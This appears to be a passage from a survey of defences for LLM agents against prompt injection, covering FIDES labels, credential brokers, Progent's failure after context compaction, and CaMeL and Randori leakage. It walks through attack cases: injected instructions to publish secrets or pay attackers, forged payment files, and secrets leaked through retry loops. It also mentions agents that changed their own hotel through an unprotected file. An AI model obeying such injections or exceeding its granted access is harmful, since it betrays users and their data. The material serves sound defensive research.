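FIDES gives each piece of data a label for trust and a label for secrecy. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. The secrecy label can be a list of permitted readers, and only people who may read every source may read the result:

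readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Costa and colleagues propose two basic rules. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. It may send data only to people on the data's list of readers. A company can require either or both, depending on the tool.

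In FIDES, the planning model chooses one action at a time, as in an ordinary agent, instead of writing the whole program in advance. FIDES puts untrusted results into variables to keep them out of the context window. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or have a separate model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable and read the text, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the rules may block its next payment or message.

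Some tasks depend on what the text contains. When a user asks the agent to schedule a meeting only if an email requests one, the agent can ask the separate model for a yes-or-no answer. A policy may accept that answer even though the email is untrusted, because an attacker who controls the email can only choose between yes and no.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An undefended agent carried out 152 attacks, while an agent using FIDES with its policies carried out none. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed.

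| Part of the benchmark | Undefended agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 per cent | 59.0 per cent |
| Travel | 70.0 per cent | 41.0 per cent |
| Banking | 98.8 per cent | 52.5 per cent |
| Slack | 93.3 per cent | 47.6 per cent |

A stronger model, o1, raised the travel result to 68 per cent. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels were certain to cover every attack. This makes the result of zero successful attacks less impressive than it looks, because a company labelling its own data would have to guess where an attacker might write.

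### FIDES in Microsoft's products

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparisons like the one in the table. They argue that an undefended agent completes more tasks partly because these comparisons don't count the approvals it would need in practice, where many products ask a person before any consequential action. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3 per cent. FIDES completed 50.1 per cent, and Prudentia, the researchers' successor to it, completed 59.1 per cent. Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and rules, so the model can look for a permitted way to do the task.

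Microsoft has since added FIDES to Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it on 20 May. In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can submit, and one report contains an instruction to publish the project's secrets. The model may follow the instruction and open the private file, but the file's label then prevents the agent from posting a public comment.

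Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for the technique in the coding agent GitHub Copilot CLI and in GitHub's Model Context Protocol server, which now labels the files and issues it returns. Copilot CLI enforces rules for selected GitHub tools but not yet for other companies' servers.

Labels can also prevent mistakes when nobody is attacking. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not know the figures yet, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails has the label

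{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent cannot send it to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco into the original email, the reply could have gone out at once.

### Keys that the model never sees

An agent needs a key to use a payment service, but the model inside the agent doesn't need to see that key. A credential broker is software that stores keys and adds them to the requests the model writes. If the model asks for a list of unpaid invoices, the broker checks the request, attaches the key, sends the request to the payment service and returns the list. The key never enters the context window, so the model cannot leak it.

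The broker should tie each key to particular services. If it attached a key to any request the model wrote, an attacker could have the model send a request to the attacker's server and collect the key there. The broker should also remove the key from any reply that repeats the original request.

The system also has to determine whose key to use, and the model shouldn't make that decision. In the hotel system that Baig and colleagues built, a gateway deletes any identity claims the client puts in a request's headers, and the list of permitted hotels comes only from a signed token. An early version of the code that reads the token accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, and converted them to ordinary ones, so two groups that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel.

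A broker doesn't help if the agent can reach the key some other way. Many agents run commands on the machine where they work, and could read a key from a file or from another program's settings. The twelve agents that changed their own hotel did so through an unprotected file. The broker therefore has to run somewhere the agent's tools can't reach.

### What an attacker can do with a hidden key

Grok's wallet lost more than $150,000 in tokens even though Bankr's system signed the payment and Grok did not handle the private key. A broker that signs, decrypts or pays whatever the model requests has the same weakness, because an attacker who can influence the request does not need the key.

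| Broker's operation | What hiding the key prevents | What a deceived model could still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a document | The attacker signing documents alone | A valid signature on the attacker's document |
| Decrypt a message | The attacker decrypting copies elsewhere | Disclosure of a message the attacker chose |
| Make a payment | The attacker paying from another computer | A payment to the attacker |

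A decryption tool of this kind is a decryption oracle if an outsider can both choose the message and obtain the result, as with the mail programs in EFAIL. The broker can then reveal everything the key protects, even if it perfectly enforces its rules about who holds the key.

Hiding the key is still worthwhile because the company can stop the misuse by disconnecting the agent, and the broker's log records what the agent requested. If the attacker had copied the key, the company would have to replace it everywhere and might not know how the attacker had used it in the meantime. But disconnecting the agent does not reverse a payment or make a decrypted message secret again. The broker therefore needs to check the document, message or payee on every call, as well as keep the key safe.

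### When a summary takes the place of the user's request

Some systems derive their checks from the user's request. Progent, for example, uses a model to turn the request into a policy, and ordinary software then checks each tool call against that policy. If the user asks only about last month's spending, the policy permits no payments, whatever the agent reads. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that this protection can fail when the software shortens the history of a long session.

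During compaction, a model summarises the earlier conversation and the agent continues from the summary. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex inserted the summary as a user message in all 1,108 recorded automatic compactions. The summary may include text from documents and attackers, but an authorizer that reads the latest user message will treat the whole summary as the user's request.

In the paper's example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. The agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the payment. The conversation is then compacted, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent derives a new policy from the summary, and this policy permits a transfer to the attacker's account.

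Fei and colleagues tested 100 combinations of task and attack. After compaction, the attacker's action succeeded in 31 with Progent and in 33 with no defence. The researchers had modified Progent to write a new policy for each request, whereas the original wrote one per session. The change was reasonable, because the agent completed the second of two tasks in 41 of 60 sessions with a new policy for each request, but in only 7 of 60 with a single policy. However, the attack results don't show how well the original version of Progent would have performed.

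The main tests also used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to write the summaries. Stronger models usually marked an injected instruction as suspicious, and the policy then left out the attacker's account, but they rarely marked false data. In a further test, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked about a notice in which the attacker had put a different number but no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases with one policy-writing model and 59 per cent with another, while policies derived from the user's own messages never permitted it.

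Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Suppose an authorizer reads text without knowing who wrote each part. Let p(genuine) be the chance that it accepts an account number from a genuine record, and p(forged) the chance that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ d,

where d measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for always distinguishable. If an attacker imitates the landlord's notices perfectly, d is 0 and the authorizer accepts both numbers equally often.

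Leaving the attacker's account out of the summary does not always help either. In the banking tests, 78 of 410 policies derived from such summaries still permitted the attacker's payment. In those cases, the summary had omitted the limit on who could be paid along with the account number, so the policy allowed a payment to any recipient.

In the researchers' remedy, the agent continues from the summary, but the authorizer receives the user's original messages. Software attaches an authentication code to each message when it arrives, using a key the agent cannot read. After compaction, the software checks that every message is present, unchanged and in order, and blocks all tool calls if the check fails. Completeness matters because a missing message might be the one in which the user cancelled a payment.

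In 40 attacked sessions, seven attacks succeeded when both the agent and Progent worked from the summary. With the remedy, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 13 of the users' tasks instead of 9. It completed 19 when the software also presented the summary as a tool result instead of a user message. Without compaction, it completed 27.

CaMeL is less exposed because it checks values instead of deriving permissions from the request. Even so, the attacker's action succeeded in 3 of 36 banking sessions after compaction. The privileged model probably read untrusted text as part of its user's request, the same problem Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents.

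On 15 October 2026, OpenAI changed the reviewer that approves Codex's actions so that it no longer attributes summaries to the user. In a test with a falsified summary, the earlier version approved 5 of 33 attacker payments and the later one approved none. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle. It worked within a single program but failed when the agent could write to the stored session, because the filter then accepted old user messages that an attacker had copied to a new place.

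### Who writes the rules

CaMeL and FIDES need a correct label for each source of data and a correct policy for each tool. To add a server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe each tool's output, write a function that assigns labels to that output, and write a policy or choose a ready-made one. Microsoft suggests taking some of this from tools' published descriptions, which can include whether a tool only reads data. This saves work but relies on the tool's developer to describe it accurately.

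Forgetting a label can remove the protection without warning. Agent Framework treats an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, and Microsoft is asking developers whether the default should be stricter. GitHub's server labels everything in a private repository as trusted, which seems risky if a company copies customers' messages into the repository.

A policy that considers only the tool and its data may also be too simple, because the same instruction can be legitimate or hostile depending on the context. Siu and colleagues argue that a correct decision would have to take into account which input caused the agent's action and whether the action serves the user's purpose. They define functions that would determine both, but present them as ideal requirements that real systems can only approximate.

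### Fewer approvals, with more depending on each

When a rule blocks a legitimate action, the usual solution is to ask a person to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues warn that frequent requests make people approve without reading, and they designed Prudentia partly to reduce the number of requests. With o4-mini, one run through AgentDojo required about 37 approvals under FIDES and 19 under Prudentia, and the two systems completed a similar share of tasks.

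Part of the reduction comes from endorsement, in which a person marks a piece of untrusted data as trusted. Suppose an email lists ten jobs for the agent, and each needs a restricted tool. The user can approve ten calls, or read the email and endorse it once. But if the user endorses the email and overlooks a harmful eleventh item, the agent can carry it out without further approval.

The researchers assumed in their experiments that people would always stop an attack. This assumption is generous, because Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6 per cent of plainly dangerous commands. People should pay more attention when they get fewer requests, but the researchers did not test that.

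### Tasks that must take instructions from a document

People often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as to pay a bill or apply a list of corrections. A rule that no untrusted text may influence a payment makes paying the bill impossible.

Garby and colleagues allow limited exceptions. Their agent, Randori, can include an endorsement in its program, but it must write the program before it reads any outside data, so an attacker cannot get it to trust a document later. On the banking tasks with Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without.

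Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori with endorsement succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. CaMeL's designers encountered the same attack in their own tests and said CaMeL is not meant to prevent it. Labeling the payment details as coming from the file does not stop this attack, because the user had told the agent to take them from there.

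CaMeL's fixed program can also be too flexible. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In some runs with policies turned off, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out many different instructions, depending on the file's contents. The attacker could then choose the action without changing the program.

A company could check who wrote a bill. Fei and colleagues suggest signed tool results, which would let the software accept payment details from a known supplier and reject an imitation. This would stop forged bills, but not bills sent by an attacker who had taken over the supplier's own systems.

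### Releasing secrets on purpose

Labels also get in the way when a user wants to share something with a new person. A director may want to send a confidential plan to an adviser who is not yet on its list of readers. Security researchers call such a deliberate release declassification.

Costa and colleagues show how a policy can allow a message to be sent if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. The director's own request would then be enough, but an instruction in a stranger's email would not. Kolluri and colleagues let users endorse untrusted data but not declassify secret data in general. They argue that a person should approve the particular message because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

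FIDES can treat small answers as safe, but they still release information. An attacker who chose the questions could recover a 128-bit key from 128 yes-or-no answers, so a policy that accepts such answers must limit their number as well as their size. Costa and colleagues did not use restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so the results don't show how well such a policy would work.

### Leaks that the labels miss

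If an agent sends a harmless greeting only when a bank balance is above a certain amount, the recipient learns something about the balance. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to confirm that labels that follow only the data do not protect every program. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels the effects of decisions based on the data.

Garby and colleagues found a gap in how CaMeL tracks these decisions. The interpreter labels a variable as secret when a program changes it because of a secret. If the program instead leaves the variable unchanged because of the secret, the interpreter has no change to label, so the variable stays public even though its value reveals which choice the program made.

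They found another leak in the software around the interpreter. If a policy stops a program, CaMeL can have the privileged model write another. Whether the policy stops a program can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. CaMeL doesn't track labels in this retry loop, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret. Garby and colleagues avoid both problems by running the entire agent, including its practice attempts, inside a language whose tracking they have proved correct.

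FIDES does not try to stop an observer from inferring information from the order of an agent's tool calls. Costa and colleagues argue that doing so would forbid nearly every public action after the agent had read something secret. They also leave timing and the size of network messages out of their model, so an observer could still identify a conversation's topic from traffic patterns, as McDonald and Bar Or did, even if every label and policy were correct.
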